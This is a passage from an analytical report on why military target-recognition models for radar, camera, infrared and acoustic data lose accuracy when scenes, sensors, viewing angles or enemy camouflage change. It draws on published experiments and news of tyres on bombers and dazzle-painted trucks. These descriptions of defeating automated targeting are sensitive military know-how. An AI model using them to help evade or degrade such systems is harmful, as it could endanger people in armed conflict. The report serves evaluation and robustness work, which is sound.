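| Position of the square only | 6.9% | 5.2% |

The figures for the training scenes are slightly too high, because Shaya also used those held-out images to choose the best version of each network. Accuracy still fell sharply in the new scenes, where a network that had identified nearly every car and truck on open ground got more than three-quarters of them wrong.

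Hiding the background raised accuracy there by eight points, so the ground in the new scenes had been causing the network to misidentify vehicles. The gain was eight to nine points in the factory and the city, and about four points in woodland.

Masking recovered only eight of the 74 points that the network lost. Shadow and layover could account for much of the rest by changing the vehicles' own echoes. The small gain in woodland fits this explanation, because no mask can remove a tree's echo that lies on top of the vehicle. But about two-thirds of the visible area in a typical "vehicle only" image is still ground and shadow, since the median vehicle fits in a box of 45 by 45 pixels and the visible square is 80 by 80. A mask that followed the vehicle's outline might recover more than eight points. Until someone tries one, nobody can say how much of the loss comes from changes in the vehicles'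 echoes and how much from misleading ground.

Differences in viewing direction probably matter little. On sandstone and bare soil, the radar took an image about every 30 degrees around each vehicle, but in the city it took one every 5 degrees, so many city images show vehicles from directions absent from training. However, the network did about as badly on the factory images, which were also taken every 30 degrees.

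ATRNet-STAR tested ten networks, which scored from 12.9 to 33.6 percent in new scenes. Its ConvNeXt reached 16.5 percent, six points below Shaya's, so training details make a difference. The test set is also easier than a real city or forest in one respect, because it leaves out some of the most heavily hidden vehicles, which the annotators couldn't label.

### Does radar pretraining help?

Developers train a foundation model on a large general collection of data before adapting it to a particular task. SARATR-X learned from about 180,000 radar images by filling in hidden patches, whereas ConvNeXt learned from ordinary photographs. One might therefore expect SARATR-X to capture more about how vehicles look on radar and to depend less on the ground around them.

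Shaya found the opposite. The two models were almost equally accurate on whole images, at 99.1 percent each on MSTAR and 91.3 and 90.8 percent on ATRNet-STAR. But with the vehicle hidden, SARATR-X scored 79.2 percent on MSTAR and 67.5 percent on ATRNet-STAR, four to six points more than ConvNeXt. A buyer who saw only the usual benchmark figure, accuracy on whole images, could not have noticed this difference.

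One possible reason, which Shaya suggests but has not tested, is that most of a radar image is terrain, so a model trained to fill in hidden patches becomes very good at terrain. He also used a single foundation model with one set of training choices, and had to enlarge the images to fit it.

It is less clear which model does better in new scenes. In Shaya's experiment, ConvNeXt scored 22.8 percent and SARATR-X 16.8 percent, but on the official benchmark SARATR-X leads by 19.5 to 16.5 percent. Neither model would be much use in the field at those rates.

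### Landmines in Italy and the United States

SULAND tests a similar shift with ordinary colour photographs. A ground robot filmed replicas of two small landmines, the PFM-1 "butterfly" and the PMA-2 "starfish", lying on the surface. The training videos show grass and gravel in Italy, in sun, cloud and shade. One test set comes from other Italian videos and a second from the United States, with different vegetation, slopes, distances and camera angles. Lekhak and colleagues corrected the labels by hand and trained 35 detectors from nine design families on the Italian images.

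They scored each detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision and recall over all confidence settings. A detection counts as correct if its box's overlap with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover.

| Detector | Parameters (millions) | Score in Italy | Score in the US | Recall in Italy | Recall in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
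| YOLOv12-Small | 9 | 90.8 | 47.0 | 84.7% | 39.7% |
| D-FINE-Large | 31 | 77.7 | 56.9 | 72.6% | 53.7% |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 62 | 77.9 | 44.9 | 76.4% | 36.1% |
| RT-DETR-XLarge | 65 | 78.8 | 18.7 | 70.2% | 18.4% |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 60 | 86.5 | 74.6 | 78.5% | 57.5% |
| RF-DETR-Large | 135 | 88.0 | 79.9 | 80.5% | 67.5% |

All 35 detectors did worse in the United States than in Italy, but by very different amounts. YOLOv12-Small fell from first in Italy to 15th in the United States, while RF-DETR-Large rose from 18th to first. A demining group that relied on the Italian scores would have chosen YOLOv12-Small, which missed 60 percent of the visible mines in the American videos. RF-DETR-Large still missed about a third of them.

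The same reversal occurs with radar. HDANet came fifth of ten networks on ATRNet-STAR's mixed scenes and first on the new ones. When the task was to detect vehicles as well as classify them, SARATR-X came first of six detectors on the mixed scenes and last on the new ones.

Larger models were not reliably more accurate. D-FINE-XLarge has twice as many parameters as D-FINE-Large but scored 12 points lower in the United States, and in the YOLOv8 family the gains stopped at the medium size. But every increase in size helped in the YOLO26 family, and the best detector overall, RF-DETR-Large, was also the largest of the 35. It is slow, handling 22 images a second on a high-end graphics processor, compared with about 400 for YOLOv12-Small on the same hardware. This matters if the detector has to run on a small robot or drone.

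The experiment doesn't show what caused the drop, because country, vegetation, slope, distance and camera angle all changed together. The American images come from only ten video sequences, and each detector was trained only once, so differences of a few points between detectors mean little. The 33-point gap between the Italian winner and the American winner is harder to attribute to chance. Mines appear in 81 percent of the American images and 27 percent of the Italian test images. This probably raises the American scores, since images without mines can only produce false alarms.

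The drop had earlier looked much worse because the original American labels had the two mine types swapped. YOLOv8 detectors trained on the original Italian labels averaged 10.1 in the United States, but the same predictions scored 35.0 once the swap was corrected. The labeling error therefore accounted for about 25 points that could have been mistaken for an effect of American terrain.

An older landmine study found a similar pattern. Lekhak and colleagues report that the detector built by Baur's team was 99.3 percent accurate on a test set only partly separate from its training data, and 71.5 percent accurate on a completely separate one. The detector also did worse when soil or vegetation covered part of the mine, and a change of background can't explain that drop.

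### How much do the remedies gain?

ATRNet-STAR allows a rough comparison of several remedies. All the figures come from its scene-change test except the 90.8 percent in the last row, which was measured on test images drawn at random from all five scenes, including the two open ones.

| Remedy | Accuracy in new scenes | Where measured |
|---|---|---|
| Show ConvNeXt only the vehicle | 22.8% → 30.8% | Shaya |
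| Show SARATR-X only the vehicle | 16.8% → 26.1% | Shaya |
| Use HDANet, which also learns to outline the vehicle, instead of ResNet-34 | 18.0% → 33.6% | *ATRNet-STAR* |
| Pretrain on radar images (HiViT → SARATR-X) | 15.8% → 19.5% | *ATRNet-STAR* |
| Train ConvNeXt on images from all five scenes | 22.8% → 90.8% (tested on all five scenes) | Shaya |

Training on images from the new scenes seems to help far more than anything else. The 68-point gain overstates the benefit, because the mixed test includes the easier open scenes and the random split puts near-duplicates of the test images in the training set. But even if those two advantages accounted for half of the gain, the remaining half would still be more than twice the gain from the next-best remedy.

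Cropping to the vehicle is easy and lowers accuracy only slightly in familiar scenes, by about two to four points on ATRNet-STAR. However, its gain depends on already knowing where the vehicle is. Shaya placed his squares using the dataset's own labels, but a system in the field would need a detector, and the detectors also did badly in the new scenes. HDANet avoids this problem by learning to separate the vehicle from the ground as part of its training. HDANet also differs from ResNet-34 in other ways, so this separation may not account for all of the 15.6-point gain.

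Researchers have tried several versions of swapping backgrounds during training. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* pairs each image with copies on blank and noisy backgrounds, and trains the network to treat them alike. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) adds a penalty for background bias instead. It criticizes an older method, which cuts many slightly shifted samples from each image, for assuming that every target has the same known size. But these studies used MSTAR, most of whose public images come from one location, so they can't show how much the methods help in a city or a forest, which Shaya leaves for later work to test.

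Pasting a vehicle onto new ground also leaves out the echoes that bounce between the two, and the shadow or layover from nearby trees. In simulations by Camus, Monteux and colleagues, leaving out the ground bounces lowered accuracy by about nine points. Training on pasted images may therefore stop a network from memorising the ground, but the network may still not learn what a vehicle looks like there.

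There is less evidence on whether collecting data in more theatres helps when the next theatre is unknown. In the same simulations, training on a mix of nine rough grounds beat training on each ground alone by only one to five points when tested on a field of open grass. The benefit could be much larger where the new ground differs more from the old, as in Maven's move from desert to the Philippines.

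Maven's deputy chief expected to need a separate model for each region, but none of these experiments compared regional models with a single general one. Regional models make sense if labelled images from each region are available, and the results for local training data are encouraging. However, a model trained in one valley can learn which field each vehicle usually stands in, score well on test images from that valley, and fail when the vehicles move to the next field or the first snow falls.

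## How much does a change of sensor, platform or viewing angle cost?

Two sensors can record very different images of the same tank in the same field at the same moment if one is farther away, uses another wavelength or views it from a steeper angle. An army can foresee many of these covariate shifts because it knows which sensors it owns and roughly how high they fly.

### What changes in the image

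For a camera, the most basic change is the number of pixels on the target. A vehicle of length L at distance R spans about

n = L · f / (R · p)

pixels, where f is the focal length of the lens and p is the width of one pixel on the camera's chip. A satellite photo with 30-centimetre pixels shows a seven-metre tank about 23 pixels long, with a gun barrel narrower than one pixel. A small drone whose pixels each cover 3 centimetres shows the tank about 230 pixels long, with a barrel several pixels wide. A model that learned to recognise tanks by their barrels in drone video will have little to go on in the satellite photo, and enlarging the photo doesn't bring the barrel back.

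Movement blurs camera images. A drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 20 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, which blurs a tank in the image by about seven pixels if each pixel covers 3 centimetres. In synthetic aperture radar, a moving target can appear in the wrong place. If a truck drives towards the radar at 5 metres per second while an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second images it from 10 kilometres away, the truck appears about 500 metres from its true position.

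Lenses, electronics and software change the image too. Wide lenses bend straight edges, and weak signals make the image noisier. Video compression discards faint detail, so a target a few pixels across can vanish from a frame that otherwise looks fine. Many thermal cameras rescale the brightness of each frame, so a fire at the edge of the view can make a warm engine look dark. A software update that changes the compression or rescaling can therefore shift the data even if the camera hardware stays the same.

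Radar adds two more variables, band and polarisation. The ATRNet-STAR radar used X band (wavelength about 3 centimetres) and Ku band (about 2 centimetres). A surface that acts as a mirror at one wavelength may scatter the other, and longer waves reach deeper into foliage. A tilted corner or a tangle of branches reflects part of the wave with its polarisation rotated. *ATRNet-STAR* reports that both variables noticeably affect the echoes from vehicles. *SAR-GTR* (2025) lists one of the dataset's official tests, which trains a model on 27,653 X-band images and tests it on 27,732 Ku-band images. The scenes, angles and polarisations are the same in both sets, so most of any drop in accuracy should come from the change of band.

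### Why radar images change quickly with angle

If a photographer walks one degree around a seven-metre truck, its corners move in the picture by about 6 centimetres at the truck's scale. Its paint stays about as bright because the paint is rough compared with the wavelength of light and scatters light in all directions. The exception is a glint off the windscreen, which can appear or disappear with a small step to the side.

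Much of a vehicle reflects radar like a mirror, because its metal panels are smooth compared with a 3-centimetre wave. A flat panel one metre wide returns a strong echo only when it faces the radar almost exactly. The echo drops to nearly nothing once the panel turns by 0.9 degrees (0.015 radians), which is the wavelength divided by twice the panel's width.

Echoes also interfere with each other. Suppose two small reflectors sit side by side, 15 centimetres apart, within one 30-centimetre pixel. If their echoes reinforce each other from one direction, they cancel after a turn of about 3 degrees, and the pixel goes from bright to dark. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* warns that even small changes in the direction or steepness of the view can change which parts of a target dominate its echo.

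Larger changes in the depression angle, the angle below the horizontal at which the radar looks down, also alter the vehicle's shadow and layover. For a vehicle 2.5 metres high on flat ground, simple geometry gives these figures:

| Depression angle | Length of shadow | Shift of the roof towards the radar (layover) |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9.3 m | 0.7 m |
| 30° | 4.3 m | 1.4 m |
| 45° | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
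| 60° | 1.4 m | 4.3 m |

### Standard and extended operating conditions

The US programme that produced the MSTAR dataset in the 1990s planned for such changes. Under *standard operating conditions*, the test data closely resemble the training data, as in the usual MSTAR test, where a model trained on images taken at a 17-degree depression angle is tested on images taken at 15 degrees. Under *extended operating conditions*, the test data deliberately differ. The programme's differences included other depression angles, a radar pointed ahead or behind instead of straight out to the side, turned turrets, different equipment on the same vehicle type, and partly hidden vehicles. The familiar 99 percent score on MSTAR was measured under standard conditions.

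The programme also planned a different remedy from the one most researchers use now. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, describe a recogniser that predicts how each vehicle should look under the current conditions and compares the prediction with the image. They contrast this with methods that match an image to measured examples, which work only in the situations those examples cover. A neural network trained on measured images has the same limitation, although it can generalise a little beyond its examples, and experiments are needed to find out how far.

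### The cost of a gap in depression angle

Shaya used ATRNet-STAR's 40 vehicle types and trained a separate network on each of the 14 possible selections of one, two or three of the dataset's four depression angles. He tested each network at the angles missing from its training and averaged the results of three runs.

Every network trained on 230 images of each vehicle type, regardless of the number of viewing angles. A network with two angles had 115 images from each angle, and a network with three had about 77. Otherwise, networks trained on more angles would also have had more images, and any improvement could have come from either.

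These are the results for networks trained at a single angle:

| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | (88.0%) | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | (87.8%) | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | (89.2%) | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | (82.8%) |

The figures in brackets come from held-out images at the training angle, and near-duplicates in the training data make them somewhat flattering.

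Across all 14 sets, mean accuracy was about 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Guessing would give 2.5 percent, so some of what the networks learned carried over to new angles. But even the smallest gap in the experiment lowered a network's accuracy by about 30 points. The Air Force program that General Simpson described went from an oblique view to one almost directly overhead, which may well have been a larger change than any of these.

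Shaya concludes that accuracy depends largely on the gap between the training and test angles. That holds for the averages, but which angles are involved matters nearly as much as the size of the gap. With a 15-degree gap, individual accuracies ranged from 37 to 72 percent. A network trained at 45 degrees did better at 15 degrees than at 60, even though 15 is twice as far from the training angle.

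He suggests, without having tested it, that shadow, layover and the strongest echoes change fastest at steep angles. The geometry supports this for layover, since the roof shifts by another 1.8 metres between 45 and 60 degrees, against 0.7 metres between 15 and 30. But the shadow changes most at shallow angles, shrinking by 5 metres between 15 and 30 degrees. Layover may matter more because it distorts the vehicle itself. Some of the loss may also come from the ground rather than the vehicle, since these networks saw the whole image and his background experiments had shown that they can learn from the ground.

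Training on more angles did not help on average. At a 15-degree gap, networks trained on one, two and three angles scored 57.9, 57.5 and 56.3 percent. The results for pairs depended on which side of the test angle the training angles lay. A pair did worse than the better of its two angles alone, by about 3 to 8 points, in all six cases where both lay on the same side, but at least as well in all four cases where the test angle lay between them. Two of those gains were under one point and could be chance, but training at 15 and 60 degrees gave 56.9 percent at 45 degrees, against 49.8 percent for 60 degrees alone.

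A developer with a fixed number of flights should therefore fly at the expected angle if possible, and otherwise at angles on both sides of it. This advice is based on tests of one network design with few images. Shaya did not test whether extra angles help when there are plenty of images at each, and the dataset's angles are 15 degrees apart, so it can't show how much a 5-degree gap reduces performance.

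### When only some vehicles have images from the new angle

A force usually has images from a given angle for some vehicles but not others. It can fly over its own trucks as often as it likes, but its only images of an enemy launcher may come from a radar looking across a border at a shallow angle. Its stored examples, which engineers call a reference library, would then be complete for the trucks but not for the launcher.

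Shaya imitated this by splitting the 40 types into four groups of ten. In each run, one group had all its 230 images at one angle, while the other 30 types had 115 images at that angle and 115 at the test angle. He repeated the run until each group had gone without images at the test angle.

| Training angle → test angle | Accuracy if no type has images at the test angle | The ten incomplete types, when the other 30 have them | The 30 complete types |
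|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% |

Adding images of *other* vehicles made the network worse at recognising the incomplete types, even though those types kept the same 230 images at the same angle. At the largest gap, the added images reduced accuracy on the incomplete types by more than half.

The likely reason is that the network learned another shortcut. During training, every image taken at 60 degrees showed one of the 30 complete types. A steep view has a short shadow and a strongly shifted roof whatever the vehicle is, so the network could learn that such an image never shows one of the other ten types. This rule fit every training image, but in the test it was wrong for those ten types, a quarter of the total.

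The errors fit this explanation. At the 45-degree gap, the network misclassified 91 percent of the images of incomplete types and assigned 89.5 percent of the images to one of the 30 complete types. About 98 percent of its mistakes were therefore complete types, compared with 77 percent if it had spread its mistakes evenly over the 39 wrong answers.

An overall score would hide the damage. With equal numbers of each type, accuracy at 60 degrees would rise from 22 to about 54 percent once the 30 types had images at that angle, and a buyer would see a large improvement. But if the ten incomplete types were the enemy's, the network would have become much less useful for finding them.

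Shaya calls these mistakes confident identifications, but he reports only which type the network chose, not its confidence. As a simple safeguard, he proposes that software compare the known angle of each image with the nearest stored example of each candidate vehicle, and pass the image to an analyst if the difference is large. The check has to cover every vehicle that might be present, because the type the network chose nearly always has examples at the test angle, so checking that type alone would rarely find a gap. But if even one launcher is poorly covered, checking every type could send every steep image to an analyst.

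Simulated images could fill the gaps, but simulating all 40 types at 60 degrees should be safer than simulating only the incomplete ones. If all the real images at that angle showed complete types and all the simulated ones showed incomplete types, a network could learn to tell simulated images from real ones instead of telling vehicles apart. It would then do badly on a real image of the launcher.

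### From trees and sky to ships seen from space

Performance on thermal infrared images can fall a long way when the platform changes. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) retrained 14 published models that find and outline small warm objects, and tested each on three public datasets. They then tested one of the models, RPCANet, on a fourth dataset, which shows tiny ships from space. RPCANet had been trained on IRSTD1k, a dataset with skies, woods and buildings.

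| Test images | Share of targets found | False-alarm pixels per million |
|---|---|---|
| IRSTD1k (same source as training) | 88.6% | 28 |
| SIRST | 92.7% | 124 |
| NUDT | 70.1% | 191 |
| Ships from space | 30.3% | 56,667 |

The false alarms are worse than the missed ships. At 56,667 false alarms per million pixels, the model wrongly marks almost 6 percent of the image. That is about 3,700 pixels in a 256 by 256 image, while the average ship covers about ten. Some of the 30 percent may be chance detections, since a model that marks so much of the sea will sometimes mark a ship. The overlap between its marks and the real outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.608 to 0.001.

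RPCANet alone can't represent the other 13 models, and it was a weak choice. In the move from IRSTD1k to NUDT, it found 70 percent of targets, the lowest share of all 14 models, while the best found 85 percent. A stronger model might well have kept more of its performance over the sea.

Moving a model to a new dataset doesn't always lower its score. All 14 models trained on IRSTD1k got a higher combined score for finding and outlining targets when they were tested on SIRST. Pang and colleagues suggest that SIRST is easier because it lacks the woods and buildings. A model can therefore lose some ability in a move and still score higher, if the new images are easy enough. To detect the loss, a tester has to compare the model with one trained on the new images.

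The space test also changed several things at once. The ships covered about a fifth as many pixels as the targets in IRSTD1k, and the images were darker. Resizing may also have contributed. Pang and colleagues resized images to 256 by 256 pixels in their main tests, and if they did the same with larger satellite images, some ships may have almost disappeared before the images reached the model.

A tester could separate the effect of having fewer pixels from the effects of the sensor, viewing angle and background by shrinking sharp images until the targets have as few pixels as they do in satellite images. Any drop in performance on the shrunken images would come from having fewer pixels, and any further drop on the satellite images would come from the other three causes. The method would also work with ordinary photographs, for example when a developer adapts a model built for drone images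 to satellite images, as the Maven team began to do in 2020. The test would need an aircraft, a satellite and a small drone to photograph the same parked trucks within the same hour.

### What to record about each image

Testers need the viewing angles of both the test and training images to calculate the gap between them, so a tester who receives a finished model needs the developer's records as well as the test data. Radar evaluators have long specified operating conditions in their tests. Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross describe AdaptSAPS, a set of test problems from the US Air Force Research Laboratory that specifies these conditions along with the performance measures and test cases.

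For the gaps in this section to be visible, each image needs at least:

- the sensor, its band and polarisation or its lens, and the version of the processing software
- the distance to the target and the size of one pixel on the ground
- the depression angle, and the side from which the sensor saw the vehicle
- the exposure time, the speed of the platform and the compression setting
- the individual vehicle and the flight

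Most of this comes from the camera settings and the flight log, so it is easy to save at the time and hard to reconstruct later. The exception is which side of the vehicle is in view, which depends on the way the vehicle was facing and has to be labeled by hand. The logged depression angle can also be misleading on hilly ground. If a tank is parked on a 10-degree slope that faces the radar, the effective depression angle is 10 degrees steeper than the logged one.

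The tester should then count the training images for each vehicle type at each angle, because the total for an angle can be large even when some types are missing. Shaya's partial library had 3,450 images at 60 degrees, but none of them showed any of the ten types that the network later misidentified.

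## How does an adapting enemy make a test set out of date?

The enemy will decide how to disguise its trucks next spring partly by watching which trucks get hit, so an army can't look up those disguises in advance as it can look up how high its drones fly or how often it snows in January. Unlike snow, which falls on every vehicle regardless of the detector in use, an enemy's changes target whatever it thinks gives its vehicles away, and it tries hardest with the equipment it least wants to lose.

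Past test data therefore tend to overstate future accuracy, and an overall score can hide which targets the detector has become worse at finding. Suppose a test contains 90 trucks and 10 air defence launchers, and a detector finds 80 percent of each. The enemy then hides its launchers better, and the detector finds only 20 percent of them. Overall recall falls from 80 to 74 percent, which looks tolerable even though the detector now misses 8 of the 10 launchers.

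### Tyres, stripes and cages

In August 2023, satellite images began to show parked Russian bombers with tyres on their wings. The defence news site The War Zone argued that Russia wanted to confuse missiles that compare camera images with stored pictures of the target.

A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, described the same trick at an event recorded in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). She said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above with tyres on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treats this as official confirmation of Russia's motive, which goes further than she did because, as Business Insider points out, she didn't specifically mention the Russian aircraft. Her remark is decent evidence that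 tyres can defeat recognition models, but she gave no figures. It doesn't show whether the tyres saved any bombers, and The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* calls their efficacy unknown.

In 2026 Russian trucks appeared with black-and-white zebra stripes, and then with a swirling pattern, while Ukrainian drones were hunting them up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the paint makes the trucks look different from the images a classifier was trained on. The paint may not help for long. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* notes that people spot the striped trucks more easily than plain ones and that infrared cameras may not be affected. A developer could also train a drone's classifier to detect the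 stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield has them.

An enemy sometimes changes how its vehicles look for reasons that have little to do with recognition software. Tank crews add cages, nets and spikes for protection against exploding drones, including drones that a person steers. The result, sometimes called a "turtle tank", no longer has the outline of a tank, so a model trained on older pictures may miss it.

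Camouflage mostly lowers recall, while decoys lower precision. Russia has painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at one air base, and at least one submarine silhouette, with a fake sail, at a naval base. Covering a bomber with tyres causes covariate shift, because the image changes but the correct label is still "bomber". A good decoy causes concept shift, because an image that would once have been correctly labelled "bomber" may now show only paint.

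People fall for decoys too. During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, Yugoslav forces built fake guns from logs and old truck wheels, and a fake bridge from plastic sheeting. That September, NATO counted 93 tanks hit. Newsweek reported the following May that Air Force investigators on the ground could verify only 14 destroyed tanks. NATO's defenders replied that the Yugoslavs had towed wrecks away. The two counts partly measure different things, since a damaged tank may leave no wreck, and neither shows how many bombs the decoys attracted. The dispute shows how hard it can be to establish ground truth in war, even for the side that dropped the bombs.

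### When the field data depend on the model

The error in use was earlier written as Σ q(x) · e(x), where *q* is the operational distribution and *e* the chance of an error. That formula treats *q* as independent of the model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, drop this assumption. With θ for the parameters of the deployed model, the sum becomes

error in use = Σ q_θ(x) · e_θ(x)

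Changing the model changes both its errors and the images it will face. A new detector may make fewer errors on today's images, but the enemy can react in ways that make the images it gets wrong more common. In their review *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call some predictions self-negating. If an app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to that road and fill it up. Similarly, a detector that relies on green paint gives the enemy a reason to repaint.

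*Strategic classification* is a special case in which each subject chooses its own reaction. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024) credits the idea to a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues, which followed older work on adversaries. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) describes the standard model. The decision maker first chooses a classifier, and each subject then changes its features from *x* to *x′* if it would gain more from the better label than it would lose by making the change.

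Suppose a detector raises a vehicle's chance of being destroyed by 10 percentage points, and a disguise would cancel that increase. It is then worth spending up to $10,000 to disguise a $100,000 truck and up to $1 million to disguise a $10 million launcher. Rational owners will therefore hide their most valuable equipment best.

The usual response to any shift is to retrain on the new data, deploy the new model and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process settles on a stable model if three conditions hold:

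- The loss, which is the measure of error that training minimises, is strongly convex in the model's parameters. It has the shape of a bowl with a single lowest point.
- The loss is smooth, so small changes in the data cause only small changes in its slope.
- The data react only weakly to the model, so a small change in the model causes a small change in what the enemy does.

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, where ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β measures how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change, and γ measures how steeply the bowl-shaped loss curves. If the ratio is 0.5, five rounds remove at least about 97 percent of the distance. If it is 1 or more, the process may never settle.

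War probably violates several of these assumptions. The loss of a deep neural network is not convex, and an enemy can respond to a minor software update with a large change, such as covering a whole air base in tyres. The basic framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but an enemy that has learned something may respond to the same detector with nets one month and stripes the next. Truck crews also don't know the classifier they are trying to beat, only which trucks burned. The theory helps explain why a test score goes out of date, but it doesn't predict when that will happen.

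A stable model may also perform poorly. If a detector never flags vehicles under nets, and analysts label only the frames it flags, the new training data will contain no nets and retraining will change little. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data they generate never contradict them.

### How much does camouflage cost?

Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are all still camouflaged. He thinks it works better in massive offensives, where targets are out in the open. He sells semi-autonomous drones, which gives him a reason to praise the technology, so the admission is more credible. But his company leaves the final strike decision to a human operator, and a low figure supports that design. He describes no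 test and can't count vehicles that nobody found, so the figure is best read as a practitioner's rough estimate.

There is less evidence from the Russian side. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that in combat footage, Russia's Lancet-3 drones struck some artillery and rocket launchers but did not go after camouflaged targets. In one video from January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle and then hit a pile of debris. Militaries choose which videos to publish, so the footage can't be used to estimate a success rate.

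An experiment at the Dutch research organisation TNO comes closer to measuring the effect of an enemy's adaptation. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They tested it on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles from seven of those types, and its performance dropped substantially. They then used image-generating AI to add camouflage to the training photographs and retrained the detector. Mean average precision rose by 20.1 points for vehicles under foliage and 14.4 points for vehicles under netting.

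The test photographs were the same both times, so those points were lost because the camouflage was unfamiliar, not because it hid too much of the vehicle. Some of the gain could have come just from more varied training images. To check this, the team also tried plain black bars in place of camouflage, and these helped less.

Multi-spectral camouflage, which aims to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, was harder to imitate. The gain was 4.4 points, and it came only after the team adapted the image generator using 14 real examples. The photographs were also mostly ground-level close-ups in which the vehicle was easy to see, so the test mainly measured the ability to tell similar vehicles apart. Camouflage may reduce a drone's performance much more, because the drone has to find the vehicle first.

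### Measuring the decline by date

A tester can measure ageing by sorting the data by date. The model trains on everything up to some month, and the tester then scores it on each later month and plots the results. A falling line isn't enough, though, because the later months may simply be harder. A second model, retrained each month on all the data up to the month before, helps to separate the two. Here is an invented example:

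| Test month | Recall, model trained to March | Recall, model retrained monthly | Loss from ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 84% | 84% | 0 points |
| May | 77% | 83% | 6 points |
| June | 68% | 80% | 12 points |

The old model lost 16 points by June. Fresh data would have prevented 12 of them.

The 12-point drop reflects changes in foliage and light as well as the enemy's changes. Civilian cars in the same footage offer a rough control, because their owners usually aren't hiding from the detector. If the detector's score falls 3 points on cars and 12 on military trucks over the same period, the season probably explains about 3 of the 12 points, assuming it affects both equally.

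No army seems to have published such a curve for battlefield imagery, and the nearest public example concerns sound. In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026) used recordings from the Ukrainian company Zvook to train models to detect small drones by sound. The training recordings came from controlled trials away from the fighting. One evaluation set was recorded in the winter, partly in combat and partly in trials. The other was recorded the following spring, entirely in combat and in new places. The F1 score below combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 100.

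| Model | F1, winter | F1, spring | Recall, winter | Recall, spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zvook's existing model | 96.4 | 69.1 | 93.7% | 59.9% |
| New model before mixing in extra noise | 96.2 | 59.7 | 92.7% | 45.3% |
| New model after mixing in extra noise | 83.2 | 75.6 | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Final combination of two models | 98.2 | 82.2 | 97.0% | 73.9% |

Zvook's existing model missed about 6 percent of the drones in winter and 40 percent in spring. The winter scores were also a poor guide to which changes would help in spring. Mixing battlefield noise into the training clips lowered the winter score by 13 points and raised the spring score by 16, so a developer who looked only at the winter results would have rejected the change.

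The drop in scores probably has little to do with enemy adaptation. In a model's representations of the recordings, the drones were much alike in winter and spring, but the background noise near the front was easy to tell apart. The places and the share of combat recordings also changed between the seasons. The team had used the winter set to tune its models, which inflates their winter scores. Two dates are also too few to trace a trend over time.

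### Can fresh data keep pace?

Moore complained that models learn too slowly. If a model needs six months to learn about tyres on wings, she said, the enemy can put something else there the next day and break it again. Gregory Allen of CSIS, who chaired the event, relayed his colleague Kateryna Bondar's view that Russian tactics change every week, so models must too. He added that developers of self-driving cars have it easier because stop signs will still be red next week.

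If the enemy changes its disguise every seven days and repairing the model takes two, the model is up to date for five days in seven, or 71 percent of the time. If the repair takes more than seven days, the model is never up to date. This estimate is pessimistic because an outdated model may still find most vehicles, and the enemy can change tactics weekly without changing the disguise on every vehicle.

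Changing a disguise is easier than training a classifier to recognize it. Humphreys estimates that a classifier would need thousands of images of striped trucks, after which the enemy could change the pattern. People have to find those trucks to photograph them, and the ones they photograph will tend to be badly hidden. Ukraine's Avengers data also reach developers after a delay. However, repainting a fleet takes time too, and a disguise that fools the software may expose the truck to a human operator. A spokesperson for Brave1 told RFE/RL that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting, but declined to give specifics.

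Moore wanted to shorten the repair by letting troops label new images and retrain models themselves. Central Command received about 100 proposals for software that would allow this, chose five, and planned to give them to five groups of users in October 2024. The vendors were not to help during the trial, because a soldier at the front would have no engineer to ask. Moore presented the idea as a hypothesis that might be wrong.

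Developers can use synthetic camouflage to prepare before the enemy acts. TNO's method can produce training images of a vehicle in a disguise that no one has yet photographed on it. But someone has to think of the disguise first, and few people would have thought of tyres, or of the cardboard box that hid two Marines from DARPA's detector.

### Proven against the last threat

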